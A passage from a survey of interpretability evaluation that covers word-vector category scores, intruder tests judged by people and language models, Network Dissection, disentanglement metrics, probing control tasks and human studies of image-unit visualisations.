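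For a category of 20 metals and λ = 5, the program checks the top 100 words of the axis. If they include nine of the metals, the score is 45, the percentage of the category found. If the 100 words at the other end include one metal, that end scores 5. A category of 60 tools with 12 members among the top 300 words scores 20. The axis gets the highest of these scores, 45. If the only other axis scores 15, the vectors as a whole score 30, the average of the two.

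With λ = 5 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, GloVe scored 12.0 and random vectors scored 5.1. The top 455 words of a random axis contain on average only 0.9 percent of a 91-word category, but random vectors score higher than that because the program keeps the best of 220 attempts, testing 110 categories at each end of the axis. The random control is essential because without it a reader could mistake 5.1 for weak evidence of meaning.

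The score doesn't penalise polysemantic axes. An axis with all 20 metals among its top 100 words would score 100, whatever the other 80 words were. Şenel and colleagues found a GloVe axis that represented housing, rooms and sciences, but their rule counts only the best match.

Some readable axes may score badly because no word list covers them. Şenel and colleagues note that no dataset can contain every possible group, since people can group *sun*, *lemon* and *honey* by colour, or *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise* by speed. They also left out lists whose words shared only a part of speech, so the modal-verb feature that Honkela and colleagues found in their e-mail data, perhaps their clearest, would probably score poorly.

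Gladkova and Drozd (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, had already made a more general objection to judging vectors by expected categories. They imagine a group of axes for feline behaviour, a category no linguistic resource would list, formed because words for cats occur near *jump*, *stretch*, *hunt* and *purr*. They warn that researchers who look only for expected structures may miss the ones the vectors actually have. In their view, a low score shows only that a particular method failed to detect something.

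Gladkova and Drozd also doubt that axes should be interpretable, because word meanings shade into each other and vectors can represent this better than a list of categories can. That is a good reason not to equate readable vectors with good ones, but anyone who wants to read the axes still needs to measure how readable they are.

### Training and scoring on word groups

Şenel and colleagues also used SEMCAT to build new vectors from GloVe, with one axis for each category. Two versions scored 51.5 and 71.3, compared with 12.0 for GloVe itself. The evaluation is circular because they built each axis to give high values to the words of a category, then checked whether those words had high values.

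Their own figures show the circularity. When they scored the better version with a random 30 of the 110 categories, its score fell from 71.3 to 38.9, because most of its axes no longer had their own category on the list. GloVe's score changed much less, from 8.4 to 12.0.

In a separate check, the researchers built the axes from 60 percent of each category's words and tested whether the held-out 40 percent also ranked near the top. This shows whether an axis extends to new members of its category, but the researchers still supplied the category itself.

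In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) trained on one set of word groups and scored on another. They assigned each of 300 groups from Roget's Thesaurus to an axis. During GloVe training, they added a loss term for each word in a group, which decreased as the word's value on the group's axis increased. Words outside the groups had no such term, but could still move towards an axis because they occurred near words in its group.

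They expected higher SEMCAT scores for axes whose concepts SEMCAT also contains, but replied that the two sets of groups came from independent sources. This rules out simple copying, but the groups can still cover the same subjects, as Roget's group for food and SEMCAT's *cooking* category largely do. A method that found equally readable themes outside SEMCAT's categories would score lower.

The scoring rule had changed as well. To recognise subgroups, such as birds within a list of animals, it now tried every group size *n* from a minimum up to the size of the category and kept the highest value of

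100 × |*S*ⱼ ∩ *V*⁺ᵢ(λ*n*)| / *n*.

With λ = 5 and a minimum of 5, five category members among the top 25 words are enough for a score of 100. GloVe scored 29.2 with these settings, and raising the minimum to 10 reduced its score to 19.2.

Şenel and colleagues compared their method with two much simpler ones. The first projects every vector onto the vectors of 300 random words, each of which becomes an axis. The second uses the average vector of each thesaurus group as an axis instead.

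| Vectors | SEMCAT score, minimum 5 | SEMCAT score, minimum 10 | Correct on semantic analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.2 | 19.2 | 78.9% |
| Random-word projections | 47.6 | 33.8 | 2.8% |
| Thesaurus projections | 65.0 | 54.0 | 12.4% |
| Modified training | 65.2 | 45.9 | 80.0% |

The advantage of the modified training over plain projection is that its vectors can still complete analogies. There is little reason to prefer it on the SEMCAT score alone, where plain projection matched or beat it.

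Şenel and colleagues' best answer to the circularity was a human intruder test. They wrote one question for each of the 300 axes of GloVe and each of the 300 axes of the modified vectors, listing four of the axis's top words and an intruder. They shuffled the questions so that the five participants couldn't tell which vectors each one came from. On average, participants found 85 intruders for GloVe (28 percent) and 212 for the modified vectors (71 percent). Random guessing would find 60 on average.

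Every participant did much better on the modified axes, where scores ranged from 170 to 242. This is good evidence that the gain does not come only from comparing one word list with another. But some of the top words are probably there because training pushed thesaurus words up the axes. Still, fewer than 6 percent of the vocabulary belonged to a thesaurus group, and words outside the groups also reached the top of suitable axes, such as *mujahideen* on the axis for warfare. Repeating the human test without any thesaurus words would show how far the gain extends to other words.

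An axis can be hard to interpret even when it is based on a human-made word group. The top words on the axis intended for taste included *polish*, *culture* and *przeworsk*, followed by *kraków* and *warsaw*. The text had no capital letters, so *polish* in the sense of refinement was spelled the same as *Polish*, which is apparently why Polish cities and the Przeworsk archaeological culture appeared on the axis.

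### Language models as intruder judges

A language model can pick out the intruder without a list of categories. Musil and Mareček (2024) tried this in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, on the 512 axes of word2vec vectors and on the 512 components that ICA found in them. Some of the ICA components, such as one representing the surnames of famous people called David, would be hard to find in any list of categories.

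The test covered both ends of every axis, which made 1,024 questions for each set of vectors. Three people found an average of 317 intruders for word2vec and 426 for ICA, or 31 and 42 percent. GPT-3.5 found about 292 and 467. GPT-4 found 273 and 524, though the paper describes this test as more limited. The ICA components were therefore easier to interpret for both the people and the models.

The percentages look low because the practical range is only about 20 to 50 percent, according to Musil and Mareček, who expected at most one end of an ICA component to be readable. The upper limit for people is closer to 60 percent, however, because someone who recognised every readable end would still guess about a fifth of the others correctly by chance.

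Musil and Mareček noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in every position. They counted a question as correct if at least three of the five answers were right. A model that always chose the second word would get only one of the five answers right and so fail every question.

The correction also changes the chance level. If a model makes five independent guesses, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the probability of at least three successes is

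10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

That is about 59 of the 1,024 questions, while Musil and Mareček's table gives a random baseline of 205 for all judges. However, a model that picks an arbitrary word and gives the same answer in every order will pass 20 percent of the questions. The right baseline for GPT-3.5 depends on how it guesses, so its score of 292 on word2vec axes can't be compared directly with the human score of 317.

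The questions also differed, because people saw the top four words of each axis, whereas GPT-3.5 received four words drawn at random from the top 20. Musil and Mareček made five separate draws, which let them estimate how much the score depended on the draw. The standard deviation was about 6 questions for ICA and 12 for word2vec, which is small compared with the difference between their scores.

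Some outside evidence supports GPT-3.5's answers. The number of questions it got right for each end of a component correlated at 0.65 with the share of the vocabulary for which that end was the strongest feature. This fits Musil and Mareček's prediction that the interpretable components would be those with most of their strong words on one side.

Musil and Mareček compare human and machine judges by total scores and do not report whether the judges succeeded on the same axes. Stammbach and colleagues had found that ChatGPT matched people's average score on the intruder test for topic models, but often succeeded on different topics. The same could be true for the axes of word vectors. Musil and Mareček's results therefore support using a language model to compare whole sets of vectors, but not to judge whether a particular axis is interpretable. They say more work is needed to find out which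 models and prompts are reliable.

### Below the top few words

Murphy and colleagues list the five strongest NNSE axes for the word *motorbike*:

| Weight of *motorbike* | Some top words of the axis |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley |
| 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak |
| 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer |
| 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys |
| 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy |

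Judges would easily spot an intruder added to *attorney*, *malpractice* and *lawyer*, and might call the axis "lawyers", but they would not predict that *motorbike* is active on it. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the axis represents accidents and litigation, which explains why *motorbike* is active but is hard to guess from the first few words.

Such weak activity is normal. With 1,000 axes, an average NNSE axis was active for about 1,818 words, and the judges saw five of them. An axis could get a perfect score with almost any pattern in the other 1,813. The weak values also add up. The four smaller weights of *motorbike* in the table total 0.68, almost as much as its largest.

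The automatic scores cover only a little more of each axis. The distance ratio also uses only an axis's top words, and GPT-3.5's questions went no further than the top 20. The SEMCAT score uses hundreds of words but counts only the members of one category. None of these studies showed judges words from the middle of an axis's active range, although questions with those words would be no harder to produce.

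A method can also get a high interpretability score while making vectors less useful. Subramanian and colleagues note that vectors with a separate axis for every word would be highly interpretable but do badly at other tasks. When Şenel and colleagues trained SPINE on a vocabulary of nearly 288,000 words, accuracy on analogies was 13 percent with its vectors, compared with 71 percent with the original GloVe vectors.

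Subramanian and colleagues argue that readable axes are useful because they help explain predictions. A classifier multiplies the values on the axes by its own weights, so explaining its answer requires knowing what the heavily weighted axes mean. The judges in their intruder test did not have to explain or predict a classifier's answer. For a word like *motorbike*, the explanation could depend on the lawyers' axis, and we would learn very little about that axis from the judges' success with its top words.

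## Scoring units against labelled concepts and known factors (since 2016)

Şenel and colleagues replaced judges with lists of words that people had already sorted into categories. Image datasets allow a more detailed comparison, because people have outlined the objects in many of them. A program can check a unit against every region of thousands of images, whereas a judge usually sees only the few images that activate the unit most.

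### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored the units of convolutional networks. Each unit applies the same filter at every position of an image, producing an activation map that shows where the unit is active.

The Broden dataset combines several labelled datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

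For each unit, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image, marks the pixels above that level and compares them with the pixels of a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels that are both active and labelled / pixels that are active, labelled or both.

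Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, the label "dog" covers 300, and 100 pixels belong to both. The union has 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 100/400 = 0.25. The real calculation sums the intersections and the unions over many images before dividing. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten dog detectors add only one to the score.

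A threshold of 0.04 is very low. In the example, 20 shared pixels would be enough (20/480 ≈ 0.042), although 90 percent of the active pixels would then be outside the dogs. But even a unit that is active only on one concept can get a low score, because it is active on so few pixels. If it is active on 0.5 percent of the pixels, all within walls that cover 10 percent, its IoU is only 0.05. If walls covered 20 percent, its IoU would be 0.025 and it would not count as a detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute figures.

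*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit located airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the network had not been trained to recognise objects.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues tested earlier reports that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as single units, which would mean that a network's own axes are not special. They used AlexNet, another image network, which they had trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in its last convolutional layer and scored the resulting axes in the same way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

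In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tested whether a network could still do its task with rotated axes. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with rotation and 51.9 percent without it. This is good evidence that AlexNet's own units match nameable concepts unusually well, and that this can't be detected from accuracy.

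Some of the rotated axes looked more interpretable than they were. For one, the most strongly activating images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. A judge who saw only the top images could have missed the difference.

Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activity during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes easily.

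### How far to trust the labels

Bau and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the program's labels. They showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the images. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that workers accepted. For these units, workers accepted 71 percent of the program's labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden had too few concepts for simple colours and textures.

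This check excluded units that people could not describe, so it doesn't show how often the program assigns a concept to such units. Like Şenel and colleagues' category score, the count of detectors misses concepts not on the list and barely penalises polysemantic units.

Counting detected concepts also favours wide layers. When Zhou and colleagues ranked networks by this count, ResNet came first, but VGG detected the most concepts per unit. Tripling the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer added many new concepts but hardly changed accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count because it reflects the variety of concepts. The share of units that are detectors would be more useful for estimating the chance that a random unit is readable.

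Some of the same researchers later kept the labels and also tested the effect of removing units. Another group had found that removing highly selective units did little harm to a network's overall performance, and suggested that studying them might be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that these units are nevertheless crucial for recognising specific classes. Removal tests provide evidence that the network uses a unit, which an IoU cannot.

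### One axis for each known factor

Researchers can list everything that varies between images drawn by a program, which they can't do for photographs. In the dSprites dataset, each image shows a simple shape with one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Researchers call these properties factors, and call a representation disentangled if each factor has its own axis.

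Studies that use known factors usually test variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers, one per axis, and reconstruct the image from them. An added penalty encourages the axes to be independent. The model never receives the factors, so researchers can use them afterwards to score its axes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score called the mutual information gap (MIG). It measures information in bits. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 2 bits. The mutual information *I* between an axis and the factor is the amount by which knowing the value on the axis reduces this uncertainty. For each factor *v* with entropy *H*(*v*), the gap is

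[*I*(best axis; *v*) − *I*(second-best axis; *v*)] / *H*(*v*),

and the MIG is the average gap over all factors.

If the best axis contains 1.5 bits of information about a factor with 2 bits of entropy, and the second-best contains 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If the two best axes contain 0.9 bits each, the gap is 0. Dividing by the entropy puts factors with few and many values on the same scale.

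Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best axis's score because a rotation can spread each factor over several axes. The best axis might still contain a fair amount of information about the factor, but not much more than the next one. The subtraction also penalises duplicates. If two axes each encode size perfectly, the gap for size is 0, although a person could easily read either axis.

The MIG doesn't penalise an axis that mixes several factors. For example, two independent factors, *a* and *b*, might each be equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a single axis might have the value 4*a* + *b*. Each combination then has its own number from 0 to 15, so the axis contains all 2 bits of information about each factor. If the other axes contain no information about either factor, both gaps are 1 and the MIG is perfect.

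*FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem in simple data about reaching movements, where a strong training penalty could gather all the factors in one axis and give a large MIG. The researchers kept using the score but excluded such cases.

### Rival scores and how far they agree

Researchers have proposed several other scores for the same purpose:

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Hold one factor fixed, vary the rest, and train a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor |
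| FactorVAE | Do the same, but use only the axis that varies least |
| SAP | Compare the two axes that best predict each factor |
| Modularity | Check whether each axis has information about only one factor |
| DCI Disentanglement | Check whether each axis is important for predicting only one factor |

The BetaVAE score can be high even if the factors don't line up with the axes, which is why its successor picks out a single axis. The last two scores evaluate each axis rather than each factor, so they penalise axes that mix factors. In the example with 4*a* + *b*, the axis is equally important for both factors, so DCI Disentanglement would be 0, while the MIG is 1.

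Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) compared these five scores and the MIG in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, presented in 2019. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of model, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. All the scores except Modularity were correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other four datasets.

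The random seed had a large effect on scores. The kind of model explained 37 percent of the variance on average, the kind of model and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. If a researcher reports only the best of several runs, its high score may therefore be due to a lucky seed.

Locatello and colleagues also proved that learning from the images alone cannot guarantee disentangled axes. If the factors are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new variables that have the same distribution and produce the same images, so the images can't be used to identify the original variables. Some assumption about the model or the data has to favour one set, much as ICA assumes that the values along the right axes are independent and don't follow a bell curve. The proof doesn't rule out success on real data, but it makes it risky to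 assume that success on one dataset will carry over to another.

A longer study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), examines more closely why the scores disagree. It shows two models that look about equally disentangled in the pictures produced by changing one axis at a time. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI Disentanglement score (0.94 versus 0.77).

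The scores can disagree partly because MIG and SAP measure whether only one axis captures each factor, while DCI Disentanglement measures whether each axis captures only one factor. The second property is closer to what a person needs when interpreting an axis. The scores also estimate the link between axes and factors differently, for example by mutual information or by how well decision trees predict a factor, and changing the estimate can change the ranking of the models.

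Repeating a score on the same models gave similar results with 10,000 examples but much less stable results with 100. The scores can therefore be reliable without measuring the same thing. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with both mutual information and decision trees. They found no consistent evidence that models with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task, although this expected benefit had been one of the main reasons to want disentangled axes.

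### Probing classifiers

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activity. It might receive a language model's vector for a word in a sentence and predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. Training the probe does not change the language model. Vision and language researchers independently began using probes on the intermediate layers of networks in 2016.

A probe can use a whole layer, so its success doesn't show that any single unit is readable. Suppose each of 100 units is more active for nouns than for other words by half a standard deviation, with independent, normally distributed noise. If half the words are nouns, the best guess from one unit is right about 60 percent of the time, while a probe that adds up all 100 units is right more than 99 percent of the time.

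A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it can reach the same accuracy after the representation is rotated, no matter how hard the new axes are to interpret. Researchers could study the direction defined by the probe's weights as a component, but they chose its meaning before training the probe. The network also may not use the information the probe decodes, which is why Shi and colleagues rank decoding lowest among their six levels of evidence.

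A probe's high accuracy could also come mostly from what the probe itself has learned. If a vector identifies the word, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn which words are usually nouns, even if the language model has learned nothing about nouns.

### Control tasks

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with arbitrary answers. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags in their data. If *walk* happened to draw "adjective", it kept that tag in every sentence. A language model has no reason to encode such tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

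selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model whose word vectors depend on the sentence:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
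| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the four probes are almost equally accurate. On the random tags, the probe with 1,000 hidden units reaches 92.8 percent, so it could also have learned much of the real task by memorising words. Dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, was the usual way to restrain probes, but it didn't help here. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped a lot and hardly reduced accuracy on the real tags.

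The probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it wrongly combined two clues, the plural ending and the use as a name. If they are right, the probe's answers depended on how it combined the clues as well as on ELMo's representation.

Control tasks can also change comparisons between layers. Linear probes correctly predicted 97.2 percent of the real tags from ELMo's first layer, 96.6 percent from its second, and 96.3 percent from a version with untrained context layers. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version, although its accuracy alone would suggest that it had gained almost nothing from training. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual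 words.

That is plausible, but the differences in selectivity come almost entirely from accuracy on the random tags, which is 65.2, 71.2 and 75.7 percent respectively. These figures directly show only that words are harder to memorise from the second layer. A layer could become more selective by losing information about word identity, without gaining any about grammar.

### Later use of control tasks

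*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a control is needed but objects to this control task. In real text, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The control task is therefore a poor imitation of a language task, because the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that gets its answers by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. But the researchers had conflicting evidence from other experiments, and they questioned the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. The vectors don't contain the random tags, but they do contain information that distinguishes one word from another, which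 makes the tags easier to learn.

Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random part-of-speech tag, much as Hewitt and Liang did.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps selectivity but assigns the random labels differently. Its probes predict whether "patching" a language model with an internal state from its step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. In one control, all states at the same position get the same random label. In another, the researchers shuffle the real labels among the states at each position, which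 preserves the success rate there but removes any link between a label and its individual state.

A probe that learned only the success rate at each position should do about equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real ones. The average advantage was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probes therefore used information in the states other than position, though this doesn't show whether a person could read that information from any single unit.

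## Asking people to predict what an image unit responds to (since 2020)

Scores based on labelled regions miss any concept that wasn't labelled, so researchers have also shown people images that strongly activate a unit and asked them to predict its response to a new image. Most of these experiments use units of convolutional networks and average each unit's activity over all positions in the image.

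### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualization produces an artificial image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A program usually starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activity. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activity, and repeats both steps many times. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Olah and colleagues published a widely used version in 2017.

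Some of the pictures look precise, showing a single thing such as a dog's eye or a whole dog's face. It is hard to tell from photographs which of the two a unit responds to, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces. An image made only to raise the unit's activity should leave out anything that merely accompanies the cause of that activity, so researchers took a clear picture as evidence that they had found what the unit responds to.

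Synthetic images generated to excite a unit look noisy without further constraints, so researchers add penalties and random shifts to make them look more natural. Some of the images' clarity may come from these additions. Researchers also often hand-picked the images they published. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that synthetic images excited units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. When they stopped generating the images at the level of excitation that photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

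### Choosing between two images

Borowski and colleagues used a forced-choice task to measure how much the pictures help people. The participant sees nine reference images that excite a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that excite it least on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant must pick the one that excites the unit more.

Someone who guesses is right 50 percent of the time. If people either know the answer or guess, an accuracy of *a* means that they know it on a fraction 2*a* − 1 of the trials, so 75 percent correct would mean that they know it half the time.

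In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units of InceptionV1. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images, 92 percent with photographs, and close to chance without reference images. By this formula, the first two scores mean they knew the answer on 64 and 84 percent of the trials. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant only as a simple baseline.

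Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That justifies the comparison, but synthetic images could still contain more precise information that this task doesn't require.

A second experiment, with 80 units and 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With the same layout as before, accuracy was 91 percent for photographs and 72 percent for synthetic images. Photographs again led to higher accuracy, but the size of their advantage differed considerably between the two experiments.

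Nine of the units in the first experiment were hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on random units, and the difference wasn't significant. This is weak evidence that published examples aren't much easier to interpret than other units, although a test with nine units and ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. The result also raises a question about the task, since Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image and couldn't say how.

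### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the unit's activity as much as possible, and in the other it left the activity as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

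The study recruited 323 crowdworkers and analysed answers from 50 in each of five groups, covering 18 units of InceptionV1. The group without reference images was right 60 percent of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67 percent (the paper's abstract gives 68). Photographs helped as much, as did a mixture of synthetic images and photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

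Simple rules that ignore the unit scored only about four percentage points lower than people who saw the reference images. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. Networks trained to recognise objects tend to have units that respond to objects, so a person can beat chance without knowing anything about the particular unit.

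The test may be too hard in some cases. The squares had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered, and for some images the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. But these problems affected all the groups, so they don't explain why synthetic images didn't help people more than photographs did.

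*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes using the same task to test MACO, a newer visualization method, on three networks. The units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class the network was trained to recognise. Because the meaning of these units is already known, even a good result wouldn't show that MACO helps with hidden units, whose meaning nobody has chosen.

### Larger and newer models

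By 2023, image models had become much larger and more accurate, and there were arguments that their units should be easier to interpret. A larger model has more units to represent its features, so it may need less superposition. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people use.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with the original two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. They chose at least 84 units at random from each model and had about 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those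 responses passed their quality checks.

Units in better models were not easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people were about 80 percent accurate on every model, and most of the differences between models weren't significant. People did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With synthetic references, they were less accurate on every model, and their accuracy tended to be lower for models that were better at classifying images.

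How well people could predict a unit's responses varied far more between units than between models. The researchers looked for properties that would identify the easier units, but neither units active in one small area of an image nor rarely active units were reliably easier to predict.

### Less extreme images

All these accuracies come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs lie at opposite extremes of the unit's activity. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment on two models with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activity. Photographs at the 99th percentile still excite the unit more than 99% of images do, yet accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

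Units that were easy to predict in the original task did not necessarily stay easy. A ranking of units based on their most extreme images may therefore be wrong for the images a network usually processes.

The harder test could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing when it is most active and to something else at lower levels. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activity has a single smooth peak, with no separate group of images that activate the unit very strongly. This makes a sudden change of meaning less likely, but a unit could still respond to a gradually wider range of things as its activity falls. In that case the harder test would be fair, and the low scores would show that the reference images describe only a small part of what the unit does. None of these experiments tested images near the middle of a unit's range.

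The task also barely penalises polysemantic units. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the nine reference images may show both, and a person can then correctly choose a new picture of a car without finding anything cats and cars have in common.

### Replacing the person with image similarity

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images look. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already tried this with an older similarity measure and checked how often its results matched people's choices of image.

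The program compares each new photograph with all the reference images. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a photograph *q* and a set of references *E*. If *q*⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit more, *q*⁻ is the other one, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the two sets of references, the program calculates

*D* = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)].

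*D* is large when each photograph looks more like its own set of references than like the other set. The program converts it into a probability of choosing correctly,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*D*)),

and averages *p* over 20 pairs of photographs. The result is the unit's machine interpretability score.

If *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the exciting references and 0.3 to the others, and *q*⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4, then *D* = 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The paper sets α to 0.16. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *D* is at most 4, and multiplying it by α would keep *p* below 0.66. Many published scores are above 0.9, so the program presumably divides *D* by 0.16 instead, which makes *p* about 0.87 in this example.

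The score predicts human accuracy well, with a correlation to the 2023 results of 0.98 for averages over models and 0.80 for single units. Each unit's human score depends on only about 30 answers, so if a unit's true accuracy is 80 percent, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 7 points by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. Coherence scores for topic models also did well on averages but much worse on single topics.

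The researchers also tested predictions made in advance. For each of two networks, they used the score to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, all previously untested, then recruited 236 people to judge them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with random units in between. The correlation was 0.85. Picking units with extreme scores makes a high correlation easier to get, but the prediction could still have failed.

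Because no participants had to be paid, the study could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The averages differed mainly because some models had many units that scored close to chance, while the best units were about equally interpretable in all the models.

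Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one network through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the score partly measures how simple a unit's feature is.

The average was already above 0.5 before any training, apparently because many of the random units responded to colour. A score somewhat above 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a unit has learned anything. Few of the human studies included an untrained network as a control, but *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes an experiment that does. Participants match sets of images that excite or inhibit a channel, for trained networks and an untrained one. The experiment uses the 50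 channels with the highest variance in each network, so its results may not hold for typical channels.

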